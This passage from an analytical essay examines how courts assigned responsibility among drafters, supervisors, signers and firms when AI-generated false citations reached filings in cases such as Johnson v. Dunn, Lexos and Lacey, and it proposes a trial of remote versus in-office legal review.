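The feedback was written, so being close to colleagues increased even comments that could have been sent from anywhere. The London partner's notes on a memo are comments of this kind. Reviewing code also resembles reviewing a brief, because in both a colleague reads someone else's text, questions parts of it and asks for changes.

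The comparison has limits. The researchers counted comments, and 22 percent more comments need not mean 22 percent more errors found. Engineers can also run a program to see whether it works, but a brief gets no such test before a judge or an opponent reads it, so catching a wrong holding depends more on a human reader. In the study, engineers who sat with their teams wrote less code, particularly the senior ones, so a law firm that brought its partners and juniors together might get more mentoring but fewer finished briefs.

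The finding is most persuasive as evidence about training. A junior who gets less feedback this year may be a worse reviewer in five years, when she is approving memos herself. The finding gives weaker support to the claim that a partner would catch fewer mistakes reading all nine cases in London than reading them in Chicago.

### A trial that would separate reading from distance

None of the experiments described here varied where a legal reviewer worked. A trial that did so would need practicing lawyers, AI-assisted memos with known errors, and drafters who could answer questions about what they had checked. The researchers would assign each reviewer at random to one of four groups:

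| | Same office as the drafter | Different office |
|---|---|---|
| Finished memo only | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Memo plus prompts and a table of supporting passages | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Reviewers in different offices could use messages and video calls. Everyone would have the same databases and time limit. Without the second row, the trial could not show whether remote reviewers did worse because of distance itself or because they had received less information.

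Each reviewer might receive four memos with nine citations each. At least one memo would have no errors, so reviewers couldn't assume that every memo was flawed. The others would contain six errors in total: an invented case, an altered quotation, a misstated holding, an overruled case, a missing contrary decision, and an open question presented as settled. The brief excerpts that Liu and colleagues built to test software could supply the first three kinds. Experienced lawyers would have to write the others and agree on the right answers beforehand.

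The researchers would record which errors each reviewer found, how many sound citations she challenged, how long she took, and what she asked the drafter.

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers in the same office catch 70 percent of the errors and remote reviewers catch 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 360 planted errors for each location, or 60 reviewers with six errors each. But some reviewers are more careful than others, so six results from one person provide less information than six results from different people. If the correlation between one reviewer's results were 0.2, researchers would need twice as many reviewers, about 120 for each location and 240 in all.

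Testing whether the prompts and the table reduce the effect of distance would take about four times as many reviewers, if that reduction were also ten percentage points. Reading all 36 cases at 20 minutes each would take a reviewer 12 hours, so even the smaller study, with 240 reviewers, would cost about $864,000 at $300 an hour.

A single firm could run a cheaper version by planting errors in practice memos for its own lawyers, as long as none of the memos could reach a client or a court. With 20 reviewers, it could not measure a ten-point effect of distance, but it could discover that hardly any of them notice when a memo omits a contrary decision. It could start fixing that problem without knowing where each reviewer worked.

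## Who answers within a firm that has several offices

Suppose the airline brief reaches the New York court with an invented case that the Chicago lawyer, the London partner and the New York signer all missed. The judge has to decide which of them to penalize and whether the firm should pay too. In American decisions from 2025 and 2026, judges looked mainly at what each person had done with the draft, not where they worked. But the distance between offices can affect who hears about a problem and how soon.

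### The legal ground for each person's responsibility

The drafter answers for her own work. The ethics rules on competence and candor bind every lawyer, however junior, and a federal judge can also use the court's inherent power to discipline her, usually after finding bad faith. Rule 11 may still apply to her even if she did not sign the paper, because it covers any lawyer who is "responsible for the violation".

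Rule 5.1 governs a supervising lawyer's responsibility for a colleague's violation. Under the ABA's model rule, she is responsible only if she ordered the violation or knew about it. New York's version also covers violations she should have discovered through reasonable supervision, so a partner who never asked whether anyone had read the nine cases would be much more likely to be held responsible there.

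The person who signs a court paper is responsible for it under Rule 11. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court called this responsibility "personal" and "nondelegable", and held that a judge could sanction the individual who signed but not the law firm. Since a 1993 amendment, a court must also hold the firm jointly responsible "absent exceptional circumstances". Bankruptcy courts apply a matching provision, Rule 9011. Judges have differed in how they treat a lead lawyer whose name appears on a paper that someone else signed.

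The firm's managers are also responsible under Rule 5.1. New York's version binds the firm itself as well, so a judge there can find that the firm broke an ethics rule without first deciding which manager was at fault.

### *Jackson Hospital*: a firm with over 80 offices

Gordon Rees has more than 1,600 lawyers in over 80 offices, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K*. Cassie Preston, one of its lawyers in Atlanta, represented a company that had provided services during heart operations at Jackson Hospital in Alabama. The hospital went bankrupt in 2025 still owing the company money, and Preston argued that some of the hospital's Medicare payments belonged to her client.

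The US Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (2025) describes a hearing on 8 July at which Judge Christopher Hawkins told Preston that her authorities did not support her. She replied that one of them, *Columbia Gas*, was specific to Medicare, but the bankrupt company in that case transported natural gas.

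Hawkins rejected Preston's argument a week later, and she asked him to reconsider. The hospital and its lender found invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed holdings in her motion. Hawkins had grown suspicious and checked the citations himself. Less than ninety minutes before the hearing on 26 August, Preston filed two more papers with further errors, including a fabricated quotation that her earlier motion had attributed to a different case.

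The judge asked whether anyone had used generative AI to prepare the motion. Preston said no and added that a younger lawyer had started it. She later admitted that her denial was false. She said she had not used AI herself but had known that someone else had, and that this person was not an associate at the firm.

Hawkins offered her a recess to talk to the firm's management. Gordon Rees (2025) told the court that she did not do so and that its managers learned of the problem only after Hawkins ordered the firm to explain itself on 28 August. By then, seven weeks had passed since he first questioned her authorities. She also never consulted the firm's bankruptcy group, which could have helped.

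Gordon Rees could have learned of the trouble sooner without anyone at the firm reading Preston's brief. The lender had asked for sanctions on 21 August. A firm with many offices can have the court's electronic notices in every case copied to a central mailbox, and have someone search them for words such as "sanctions" and "show cause". That would have warned management five days before the hearing at which she misled the judge.

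In June 2023 the firm had told its lawyers to get approval from the information technology department before using AI programs, and to verify any AI-generated material before it left the firm. It revised this policy on 30 July 2025, before management knew about the case, adding a link to a list of permitted and forbidden tools and putting more emphasis on verification.

After the judge's order, Gordon Rees paid the full $55,721.20 in legal fees that the hospital and its lender had claimed, without disputing the amount. It listed about 2,700 documents that Preston had prepared since joining, and a partner picked out the court filings with legal citations and checked them. The partner found an AI-generated error in one more case, in Georgia, and the managing partner of the Atlanta office took over that case. The firm also assigned a partner to every matter Preston had been handling alone.

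On 19 September the firm adopted a cite-checking policy. Its lawyers must check every filing in full to see whether the cited cases are still good law and whether the filing describes them accurately. A lawyer may instead confirm that another lawyer on the file has done the check, but cannot delegate the duty to confirm. The policy would have stopped Preston's motion if she had followed it. But a New York signer who relied on a colleague's confirmation would still not meet the standard in *Park v. Kim*.

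### What the regional and office managers had to do

Gordon Rees trained its partners on the two policies at a retreat in October. It then relied on its regional oversight partners and the managing partner of each office to make sure everyone else knew about the policies and the *Jackson Hospital* case.

Hawkins found a gap in this arrangement. The firm's chief legal officer, Ronald Giller, who had traveled from New Jersey for the hearing, said that nobody had recorded the retreat session and that managers had taken its message back to their offices. He had no specific record that Preston had acknowledged either version of the AI policy. Preston said she had reviewed the firm's handbook when she joined but did not remember everything in it. The firm had begun tracking signed acknowledgments within the past year, and Giller believed its risk department kept them.

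In a firm of this size, a message passed from one manager to the next can easily miss people. If the office managers reached 95 percent of 1,600 lawyers, 80 would not have heard it, and head office would not know which ones. Hawkins therefore ordered the firm to send his opinion and both policies to every lawyer, get an acknowledgment from each within thirty days, and certify to the court that it had done so. Managers can use the signed acknowledgments to see whom they have missed, but not to tell whether a lawyer understood the policy or will follow it.

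He did not otherwise penalize the firm, finding that it had taken reasonable steps before and after his order and had not acted in bad faith. He publicly reprimanded Preston, revoked her permission to appear in his court, and sent the opinion to the bar authorities in Alabama and Georgia. If she still represented the firm's clients, she also had to give the opinion to her clients, her opponents and the judges in her pending cases. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* reported that she had left the firm by then. He imposed no fine, partly because she had withdrawn the motion when he invited her to.

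No supervising lawyer received a penalty. Preston was the lawyer responsible for the case and signed the papers, and the opinion does not identify anyone who reviewed them. Gordon Rees paid the full cost of the error and accepted responsibility for what its lawyers did, even though the result might seem to reward a firm for having no supervisor on the file whom a judge could blame.

### *Johnson v. Dunn*: false citations added by a supervisor

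Most firms expect senior lawyers to catch juniors' mistakes. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a partner at the firm Butler Snow introduced false citations and a more junior lawyer failed to catch them. The *Sanctions Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama sets out what each lawyer at the firm did.

The firm was defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner against a prisoner's lawsuit. William Cranford drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and five were false. Cranford corrected grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He told the judge that he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added. In one of the drafts, Reeves's changes were not marked as new.

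William Lunsford led the practice group and was the principal lawyer on the state's contracts with the firm. He did not review the first motion. He scanned the second on a Sunday evening, concentrating on the facts and headings, and replied within about fifteen minutes. He assumed that whoever added a citation had checked it.

Judge Anna Manasco found that all three had acted in a way tantamount to bad faith. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings. Cranford had signed without even a spot check. Lunsford had allowed Cranford to use his name but had neither checked the motions nor asked anyone else to do so. A lead lawyer who assigned the check to a colleague and made sure it happened might therefore avoid the criticism she made of Lunsford, but this would not excuse the signer.

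She released two other lawyers whose names were on the papers. Daniel Chism, an associate, had received the drafts by email but had not worked on them and had no supervisory role. Cranford had added Lynette Potter's name by mistake. Butler Snow's general counsel said the firm had no specific policy on whose names should appear on a filing and left the choice to individual lawyers. A firm with several offices would benefit from such a policy, because a lawyer in one office may not know that a colleague in another has used her name.

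Manasco reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that they also had to give a copy of the order to every lawyer at the firm. Shipley, in *Federal judge issues scathing order against three Alabama attorneys*, quotes Manasco's view that a fine would not remedy misconduct this serious.

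Butler Snow itself faced no penalty. Since June 2023 it had required lawyers to get written permission from a practice group leader before using tools such as ChatGPT for research, and then to check the results by traditional methods. After the errors came to light, it paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. The 28 lawyers who did the review found no more fabrications. If each citation took 20 minutes and each hour cost $300, as in earlier examples, such a review would take 800 hours and cost $240,000, far more than any fine described here.

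The policy helped the firm but made matters worse for its lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that Manasco cited the firm's warnings and controls as a reason to go beyond a fine and reprimand. The policy required Lunsford's permission, but Lunsford had never received a request. Reeves had been using AI products since about March 2024, at first for personal matters and later for background research at work. A manager who receives no requests under such a policy should therefore ask people which AI products they are using.

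The motions concerned discovery, so Rule 11 did not apply, as in *Hill v. Workday*. Manasco had to rely on her inherent power and look for bad faith in the firm's own conduct. If the same citations had appeared in an ordinary brief, she would have had to consider the rule that makes firms jointly responsible.

### The Illinois order: several reviewers and a false case

In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, decided on 5 December 2025, an Illinois judge ordered a firm to pay $50,000 and "the individual attorney" to pay $10,000, according to Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*, which names neither. The attorney was apparently the partner who had drafted the false passage.

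The drafter had eleven years' experience and had used ChatGPT to write part of a brief filed after the trial. She said she knew that AI could hallucinate but not that it could invent cases, although another court had already sanctioned her for a motion with at least twelve invalid citations. She said she had known that other partners would review her work, and they did. The lead lawyer said he did not regard checking the cases as part of his final review. The drafter could therefore rely on the reviewers, and the lead lawyer on whoever had written each passage, without anyone opening the cases.

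The firm had about 440 lawyers. It had once required approval from its leadership and its technology department before anyone used AI in a brief. By the time of the error, it required only that lawyers who used AI review the output "meticulously". The drafter and several colleagues had published articles warning about unverified AI.

In the judge's view, the lawyers' most serious misconduct came after the original mistake, when they had had time to find and disclose the full extent of the errors. The lead lawyer argued that only one of the brief's 58 cited cases was false. The plaintiffs then identified fourteen places where the cited cases did not support the brief, as well as AI errors in two earlier filings. If each of the fourteen involved a different case, almost a quarter of the brief's citations were wrong.

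### *Mattox* and *Cassata*: what a supervisor must show

*Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, the Oklahoma decision that Judge Kang cited in *Hill* and the Supreme Court, Suffolk County, quoted at length in *Cassata v. Macrina*, offers a test for cases like these. A judge asks whether a person checked every authority before filing, and whether the lawyers promptly disclosed the use of AI and corrected the record. The judge also asks whether supervisors exercised real oversight with firm-wide safeguards, and counts the lack of a policy against the firm.

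In *Mattox*, the court found 31 errors across eleven filings for which a lawyer had used ChatGPT. The judge fined the drafter $3,000 and a referring lawyer $2,000, although the referring lawyer had neither drafted nor signed the filings. The judge imposed a further $1,000 fine for the role of counsel of record and managing partner, and two firms had to share $23,423.90 of the other side's fees. The judge said that a lawyer of record is accountable for a filing "regardless of degree of involvement". That is stricter than *Johnson*, in which Chism's name was on a motion but he was not sanctioned because he had not worked on it. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if the *Mattox* statement applies mainly to lawyers with authority over a case.

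*Cassata* applied the test to a firm with a policy. The drafter, Maria-Eleni Kiousenterlis, had been a lawyer for just over a year. She said she had not used AI but had copied a brief she found on Westlaw without checking it. Justice Kevins doubted this, but thought it would be no excuse even if true. The firm's handbook covered AI but not copying from other people's briefs, and her supervisor, Thomas Fleming, admitted that the omission might be a gap in the firm's policy.

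Fleming said that nothing in his review had suggested a problem, and that he didn't "really know how to use any AI stuff", although he thought the firm had recently acquired the AI version of Westlaw. Kevins held that Fleming could not properly supervise an associate's use of a tool he did not understand. When the other side complained, Fleming and another senior lawyer revised Kiousenterlis's letter to the court. The letter apologized for "citation inaccuracies" without admitting that some of the cases did not exist. Kevins treated this as a second failure of supervision.

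Sullivan & Cromwell responded differently in *Prince Global*, reporting its own false citations in April 2026. Such candor would help a firm under the second part of the *Mattox* test but not the first, because an opponent had to find the errors.

The penalties in the other five cases fell on different people:

| Case | Drafter | Supervising lawyer | Lead lawyer or signer | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
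| *Jackson Hospital* | Whoever used the AI was not publicly identified | None penalized | Preston: reprimand, removal from the case, notice to state bars | Paid $55,721.20 voluntarily; no sanction, but had to get acknowledgments |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Cranford, who also signed: reprimand, removal, referral to the bar | Reeves, who added the citations: the same | Lunsford, who led the group: the same | Released |
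| *Jordan* (Illinois) | $10,000, apparently | No separate penalty reported | Criticized; no separate penalty reported | $50,000 |
| *Mattox* | $3,000 | Counsel of record and managing partner: $1,000 | Referring lawyer of record: $2,000 | Two firms shared $23,423.90 in fees |
| *Cassata* | $1,000 | Fleming: $1,000 | No separate lead lawyer | $8,000 in fees and costs |

Only *Jackson Hospital* clearly involves people in different places, with a lawyer in Atlanta, a court in Alabama and a chief legal officer who came from New Jersey. No offices are named in *Cassata*, and the account of *Jordan* does not include where the reviewing partners worked. In *Johnson*, Manasco assessed each lawyer by role and conduct. These cases therefore give little direct evidence of whether a judge would treat a remote supervisor more leniently, though none of the supervisors succeeded by pointing to someone else's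 check.

### Whether a written policy protects the firm

The argument for protecting firms is that they cannot watch every lawyer all the time. If a firm has told its lawyers to verify AI output and one of them disobeys, the firm has done what Rule 5.1 requires, and a penalty would punish it for something it tried to prevent. *Johnson* and *Jackson Hospital* support this argument. In each case, the judge relied on policies the firm had adopted in 2023, well before the errors, and on its response afterward.

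But the firms in *Jordan* and *Cassata* also had policies, and both had to pay. One explanation is that the firms behaved differently afterward. Gordon Rees and Butler Snow accepted responsibility, looked for other errors and spent heavily on putting things right. In *Jordan*, the lead lawyer said there was one false citation and left the plaintiffs to find the rest. In *Cassata*, two senior lawyers approved an evasive letter.

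The legal standard explains the difference equally well. Both Alabama judges had to find bad faith or something close to it before they could sanction the firms on their own initiative, and a firm with a sensible policy is unlikely to have acted in bad faith. Kevins could apply New York's rules on frivolous filings and reasonable supervision, and she ordered the firm to pay even though she found that Kiousenterlis had not intended to deceive anyone. There are too few cases to tell how much of the difference came from the firms' responses and how much from the law.

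Courts also looked at how a policy worked in practice. Hawkins wanted proof that every lawyer had received it. Kevins wanted a supervisor who understood the tools his associate used, and rules that covered copied briefs as well as AI. Manasco criticized a routine in which no one checked the citations a partner had added. Butler Snow responded with a plan to check all legal authority before any filing. Its general counsel said the firm needed to tell junior lawyers to verify what they sign, even if it came from a senior colleague.

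For the airline brief, the firm could meet most of these demands by naming one person to check the final version, including any citation that the London partner adds after the Chicago lawyer finishes her table. The partner would ask for that person's written confirmation before approving the brief.

A policy can also shift blame onto the people it is supposed to guide. Gordon Rees told the court that following its policy would have avoided the problem, which was true but placed the fault on Preston. Butler Snow's warnings contributed to the heavier penalty for its lawyers. A firm could exploit this by writing strict rules it does not enforce, then treating any mistake as an individual's disobedience. The English tribunal in *UK and Munir* resisted a similar shift of blame when it held the supervising solicitor responsible for an argument his junior had written.

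How far a policy protects a firm under Rule 11 is partly an open question. Hawkins quoted the requirement to hold firms jointly responsible except in exceptional circumstances, but declined to sanction Gordon Rees because its steps had been reasonable. He did not say whether reasonable steps count as exceptional circumstances. If they do, the exception could cover most well-run firms, which is hard to reconcile with the word "exceptional". A New York judge would not have to follow his decision, and in *Mata* the judge fined the firm together with its two lawyers.

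## Who answers when several firms or countries are involved

A firm can order all its lawyers to follow one checking procedure. When two firms share a case, neither can give orders to the other's lawyers or look through their files. The firm that receives a draft may assume the sender checked the citations, while the sender assumes that whoever files the brief will check them. Asking whether the citations were checked can also feel rude when the sender is a respected specialist.

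Signature blocks add to the risk because lawyers often list the whole team under a brief, including people who only fixed typos. A court may treat each name as a signature under Rule 11, so a lawyer whose colleagues asked her only for limited edits may have vouched for all the law in the brief.

### *Lexos*: five lawyers and two briefs

Lexos Media owns patents on changing the cursor image on a website and sued the retailer Overstock in the federal court in Kansas. Three of its lawyers worked at Buether Joe, a Dallas firm, and a fourth, Sandeep Seth, had his own small practice in Houston. The court admitted these four for this case only, an arrangement called *pro hac vice*. David Cooper, a partner at a Topeka firm, was local counsel.

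In June 2025, Overstock asked the judge to exclude Lexos's technical expert because he had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image". Seth, whose mother and aunt were dying at the time, wrote most of the response himself. He explained in *Response to Show Cause Order* (Cooper, Joe and colleagues, 2026) that he then asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and copied several into his draft. About a week later he told it to act as a judge and write an order in Lexos's favor, because he thought this would produce the most relevant cases. He meant to check the results but never did.

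In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), Judge Julie Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas listed eleven errors in court filings. One cited case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist, and its docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson herself had handled. Lexos's response also attributed an invented quotation to *Liquid Dynamics*, a real decision of the appeals court that hears patent cases, to the effect that an expert's use of the wrong definition was no reason to exclude him. The real decision upheld the exclusion of expert evidence that rested on a wrong reading of the patent, so anyone who read it would have seen that it supported Overstock.

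Three of the false quotations also went into a second brief, which opposed Overstock's request for judgment without a trial. Robinson publicly admonished all five lawyers and then graded the other sanctions:

| Lawyer | What he did with the two briefs | Further sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Seth, Houston | Added ChatGPT's citations without checking them or telling his colleagues | $5,000; removal from the case; report to his state bars; new checking procedures |
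| Christopher Joe, Dallas, lead lawyer | Never looked at either brief | $3,000; new checking procedures |
| Kenneth Kula, Dallas, senior counsel | Read neither; was on holiday abroad when Cooper filed them | $3,000 |
| Cooper, Topeka, local counsel | Read both on the day they were due, but checked no citations | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell, Dallas, associate | Wrote other parts of the second brief; added exhibit numbers and small corrections to Seth's response | None |

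Robinson held that all five had broken Rule 11, because each had allowed his name on the briefs and none had verified the cases. She did not accept honest trust in a colleague as a defense. She noted that Joe and Kula could have avoided the risk by leaving their names off. Doell had also broken the rule, but she thought his superiors had put him in "an untenable position". Nobody had asked him to review the substance of the response, and its author had thirty years' experience.

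Cooper argued that he had reasonably relied on Seth and Doell, but Robinson disagreed. Visiting lawyers cannot file papers directly in that court, and she wrote that local counsel's signature gives their filings "a presumption of legitimacy". Cooper also had some reason to be careful, since he had found and corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft. As a Topeka lawyer, he was probably the best placed of the five to question an unfamiliar case against the City of Topeka.

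His fine was a third of Joe's, partly because he had read the briefs. Robinson also gave great weight to his apology, his firm's new rules and his promise not to sponsor visiting lawyers in new cases for twelve months. Joe and Kula had accepted no responsibility. They relied on Buether Joe's ban on using AI, which did not apply to Seth and included no procedure for checking what he sent them.

The client, Lexos, probably lost more than the $12,000 its lawyers had to pay, because Robinson let it delete the false material but not replace it with better authority. That left the response with three of its original case citations. In *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026), Seth told Law360 that firms should not use AI to research case law "without strict independent verification policies".

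### *Lifetime Well*: local counsel and a new graduate

A week before the *Lexos* ruling, a federal judge in Philadelphia dealt with a similar failure between two firms. *Lifetime Well LLC v. Ibspot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026) concerned an online retailer's sale of a hearing aid. The retailer's usual lawyer, Yen-Yi Anderson of New York, brought in Jeffrey Goldin as local counsel. Goldin swore to the court that he would remain responsible for her conduct and filings.

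Anderson's firm wrote a motion to dismiss without asking for Goldin's input. Goldin signed and filed it without reading the cited cases. The judge and his staff found at least eight places where the motion misquoted a case, cited it for a point it did not support, or relied on law from the wrong jurisdiction.

Anderson blamed a new law graduate in her office, who had used two of LexisNexis's AI products for the research. She said she had asked the graduate to double-check every citation and was assured that this had been done. She also argued that she could reasonably assume a 2025 graduate of a well-known law school had learned not to use AI recklessly. Kearney replied that a signer cannot leave the checking to a trusted subordinate.

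He was also troubled by what Anderson did next. On 18 November 2025, the other side pointed out a quotation that did not exist. The same day, Anderson's staff caught the graduate using AI in two other cases. A week later, the firm filed another brief without rechecking the motion. When the judge demanded an explanation, Anderson ran the graduate's notes on the citations through AI-detection software, but she did not claim to have read the cases herself.

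Anderson fired the graduate. Kearney thought this put the responsibility in the wrong place, because less experienced lawyers "can fairly expect supervision". He ordered Anderson to pay $4,000 of her own money to a New York legal project for entrepreneurs, and to send his opinion to the judges and lawyers in the other two cases.

Goldin paid nothing. Kearney wrote that "local counsel is not a rubber stamp", but gave him credit for accepting responsibility and taking a course on AI. Goldin had to send the opinion to an association of intellectual property lawyers in Philadelphia. In Kansas, Cooper made a similar mistake and responded in much the same way but paid $1,000, so the amount depends a good deal on the judge.

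The two firms also changed how they work together. Anderson's firm must now send Goldin each draft at least 48 hours before the deadline, with a table of authorities and a copy of every source, and Goldin certifies his review when he files. The motion to dismiss was due five days after the court reopened the case, so under this rule the New York firm would have had about three days to write it, including part of a weekend. Firms that adopt such a rule will sometimes have to ask the court for more time.

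### *Lacey*: an outline without a label

Goldin knew that he was signing another firm's work. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the AI research was introduced at an earlier stage, in an outline that a second firm turned into a brief. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey in a suit against her insurer, State Farm. The short brief addressed whether State Farm could withhold certain documents as confidential legal communications.

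On 9 April 2025 Trent Copeland of Ellis George emailed K&L Gates an outline with case citations. He had prepared it partly with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini but did not mention this. He later admitted that "this problem began with me", according to ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms*.

The lawyers' sworn statements, attached to the sanctions order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), show how the errors got through K&L Gates. Keian Vahedy, an associate there, drafted the brief and verified the cases he had found himself on Westlaw, but not those in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and believed that Copeland's citations had already been checked. Ryan Keech, a senior colleague, commented on the draft in general terms. Copeland then said his own firm would finalize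 and file it. Keech "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that this would include checking the citations.

K&L Gates had therefore relied on Ellis George for two checks, one before the outline arrived and one after the draft went back, but apparently neither took place.

The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed as special master, an official who handles part of a case for the judge. He found some of its authorities persuasive and looked them up. When he could not verify two of them, he emailed the lawyers. They filed a revised brief the same day without those two citations but with about six other AI errors. Vahedy emailed Wilner to thank him for catching the mistakes. Wilner wrote that K&L Gates had resubmitted the brief, but Keech swore that Copeland had filed it. Even afterward, an outsider could not easily tell which firm had done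 what.

About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner struck the briefs and refused Lacey the documents, although he accepted that she had done nothing wrong. He ordered the two firms to pay State Farm $31,100 jointly, so State Farm could have collected the whole sum from either. At 20 minutes per citation and $300 an hour, as assumed in earlier examples, checking all 27 would have cost $2,700.

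He called the episode "a collective debacle" and sanctioned no individual lawyer. But he wrote that Copeland had put his colleagues "in harm's way" by sending them AI research without telling them, and he criticized K&L Gates for not checking it. K&L Gates had blocked its lawyers from using legal AI tools until they completed training, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access. Like Buether Joe's ban, that policy did not cover text from another firm. The two lawyers could have protected themselves by asking Copeland whether he had used AI and who had read the cases.

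### LiveVideo: a lawyer who lent out his login

A lawyer's signature offers no protection if the lawyer never sees the filing. In federal court in Manhattan, Alfred Constants represented LiveVideo.AI, which sought billions of dollars over the sale of Paramount. On the morning of a hearing in February 2025, someone filed a new motion through his account in the court's electronic filing system. Constants told the magistrate judge that a paralegal had written it and that he had neither reviewed nor filed it.

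In *Livevideo.AI Corp v. Redstone*, Moses (2025) ruled that a lawyer breaks Rule 11 by letting others use his name or login to file papers he has not written or reviewed. By August, Moses had found substantial evidence that the real author of the filings was Brad Greenspan, the company's founder and chief executive. Years earlier, a California court had found that another of Greenspan's lawyers let him file papers through the lawyer's account.

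Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) covers the case through its latest ruling. One brief still contained a line in which a chatbot introduced its own rewritten text. Moses treated this as evidence that Constants had abandoned his duties, and she would have recommended a sanction even if a person had written every word. In September 2025 a district judge adopted her recommendations, imposed a $10,000 penalty on the company and Constants jointly, restricted further filings and referred Constants to the court's Grievance Committee. More motions with invented cases followed. In June 2026 the judge awarded the defendants $85,056 in fees and costs and referred Constants to the committee again.

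Local counsel may be tempted to share her court filing login with a visiting firm that finishes a brief late at night in another time zone. If she does, she loses her last chance to stop a bad filing but remains responsible for it.

### Contractors and staff abroad

Law firms also send research and document review to outside contractors, some of them in other countries. In Formal Opinion 08-451 (2008), issued long before generative AI, the ABA's ethics committee allowed lawyers to outsource legal work, even the drafting of court papers by foreign lawyers, as long as they remain responsible for the result. Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require lawyers to supervise these contractors much as they would their own staff.

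The committee suggested that, before hiring a company, the lawyer consider checking references, interviewing the people who would do the work, and asking how the company protects its premises and computers. For work abroad, she should find out how the country where it is done trains and disciplines its lawyers. If either is weak, she has to examine the work more closely. She should also ask whether local authorities could seize the client's documents.

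The committee recognized that supervision is harder when the contractor is thousands of miles away, and that electronic messages may not fully make up for the distance. It also applied a stricter standard for client consent than it had for temporary lawyers under a firm's close supervision. A lawyer generally needs the client's informed consent before sharing confidential information with an outside company.

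AI makes two of these duties harder to meet. Suppose the firm in the airline example pays a company in India to prepare the table that matches each citation to a supporting passage. A worker there could paste the nine cases into a chatbot and copy its answers, and the table would look the same as one based on careful reading. If he also pasted in the firm's memo, he might disclose the client's secrets to a software company that neither the client nor the firm had approved.

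The contract should therefore name the tools the company may use, require it to mark anything AI produced, and forbid it to subcontract the work without permission. The Chicago lawyer can check the table by opening each case at the page listed. The New York signer still has to read the cases, because *Park v. Kim* makes no exception for work a contractor has already checked.

In England and Wales, the SRA's code for firms makes a firm accountable for the work of its contractors as well as its employees. The co-counsel in *Lexos*, *Lifetime Well* and *Lacey* all practiced in the United States, so those rulings do not show how a judge would treat a firm whose offshore contractor had used AI without telling the firm. Under their reasoning, the signer could expect little leniency, though the penalty might be affected if the contractor had lied about using AI.

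### Where a lawyer may practice

Model Rule 5.5 forbids lawyers to practice where they have no right to, or to help someone else do so. A lawyer from another state may still work on a matter temporarily in several situations, including when she works with a locally admitted lawyer who "actively participates" in it. If local counsel merely lends her name, the visiting lawyer could therefore be in breach of the rule, at least on advice and other work outside a court case. In court, the visiting lawyer needs the judge's permission, which may have its own conditions. Kansas, for example, requires local counsel to participate "meaningfully".

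These exceptions cover lawyers admitted elsewhere in the United States. The ABA has a separate model rule for temporary practice by foreign lawyers, which states may adopt or change. If the London partner is qualified only in England, his safest course is to work through the New York signer and avoid presenting himself as a New York lawyer. Similarly, under Opinion 08-451, a contractor without a local license may ordinarily assist a licensed lawyer who stays responsible for the work.

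Working from home in another state is usually less of a problem. In Formal Opinion 495 (2020), the ABA committee said a lawyer may practice the law of the state where she is licensed while living in another, if the state where she lives does not prohibit it and she does not present herself as a local lawyer.

England and Wales place fewer restrictions on who may do legal work. Anyone may give general legal advice, and only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, require authorization.

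### Whose rules apply

Model Rule 8.5 covers who can discipline a lawyer and which state's conduct rules apply. A state can discipline any lawyer it has admitted, wherever she did the work, and any other lawyer who provides legal services in the state. Illinois and New York could therefore both investigate the Chicago lawyer over the airline brief.

For work on a case already before a court, the model rule applies the conduct rules of the place where the court sits, unless the court's own rules provide otherwise. For other work, it applies the rules of the place where the lawyer acted or, if her conduct mainly affected another place, the rules of that place. She cannot be disciplined if she followed the rules of a place she reasonably believed her conduct would mainly affect.

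Which state's rules apply can change the result for a supervisor. Suppose a Chicago partner also worked on the airline brief and never asked whether anyone had read the cases. Under the model version of Rule 8.5, Illinois would judge him by New York's stricter Rule 5.1 because the court sits in New York. That rule also covers violations he should have discovered. But states have changed Rule 8.5 as well. New York's version applies the rules of the place where the court sits only to lawyers whom that court has admitted. For other lawyers, the choice depends mainly on where they are licensed. An English solicitor in London would also remain answerable to the SRA.

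Even Rule 11 can lead to different results in different federal courts. Robinson and Kearney both raised the false citations on their own initiative, and neither had to find bad faith before imposing a sanction. The federal district court in Kansas noted that the Second Circuit requires bad faith when a judge acts on their own initiative and the lawyer has had no chance to withdraw the paper. Local counsel who made Cooper's mistake in New York might therefore escape a Rule 11 fine. But the judge could still refer the lawyer to a disciplinary body, as the Second Circuit did with Jae Lee in *Park*.

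### What two firms can agree in writing

The official comment on the ABA's competence rule says that lawyers from different firms should ordinarily consult each other and the client about who is responsible for what. The agreement between Anderson and Goldin is one model. According to Cooper and colleagues, Cooper's firm planned another, in which outside lawyers would have to tell both the firm and the client when they use generative AI, and local counsel would check every citation independently.

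Two firms could combine these ideas and add terms that would have prevented the failures in *Lacey* and LiveVideo:

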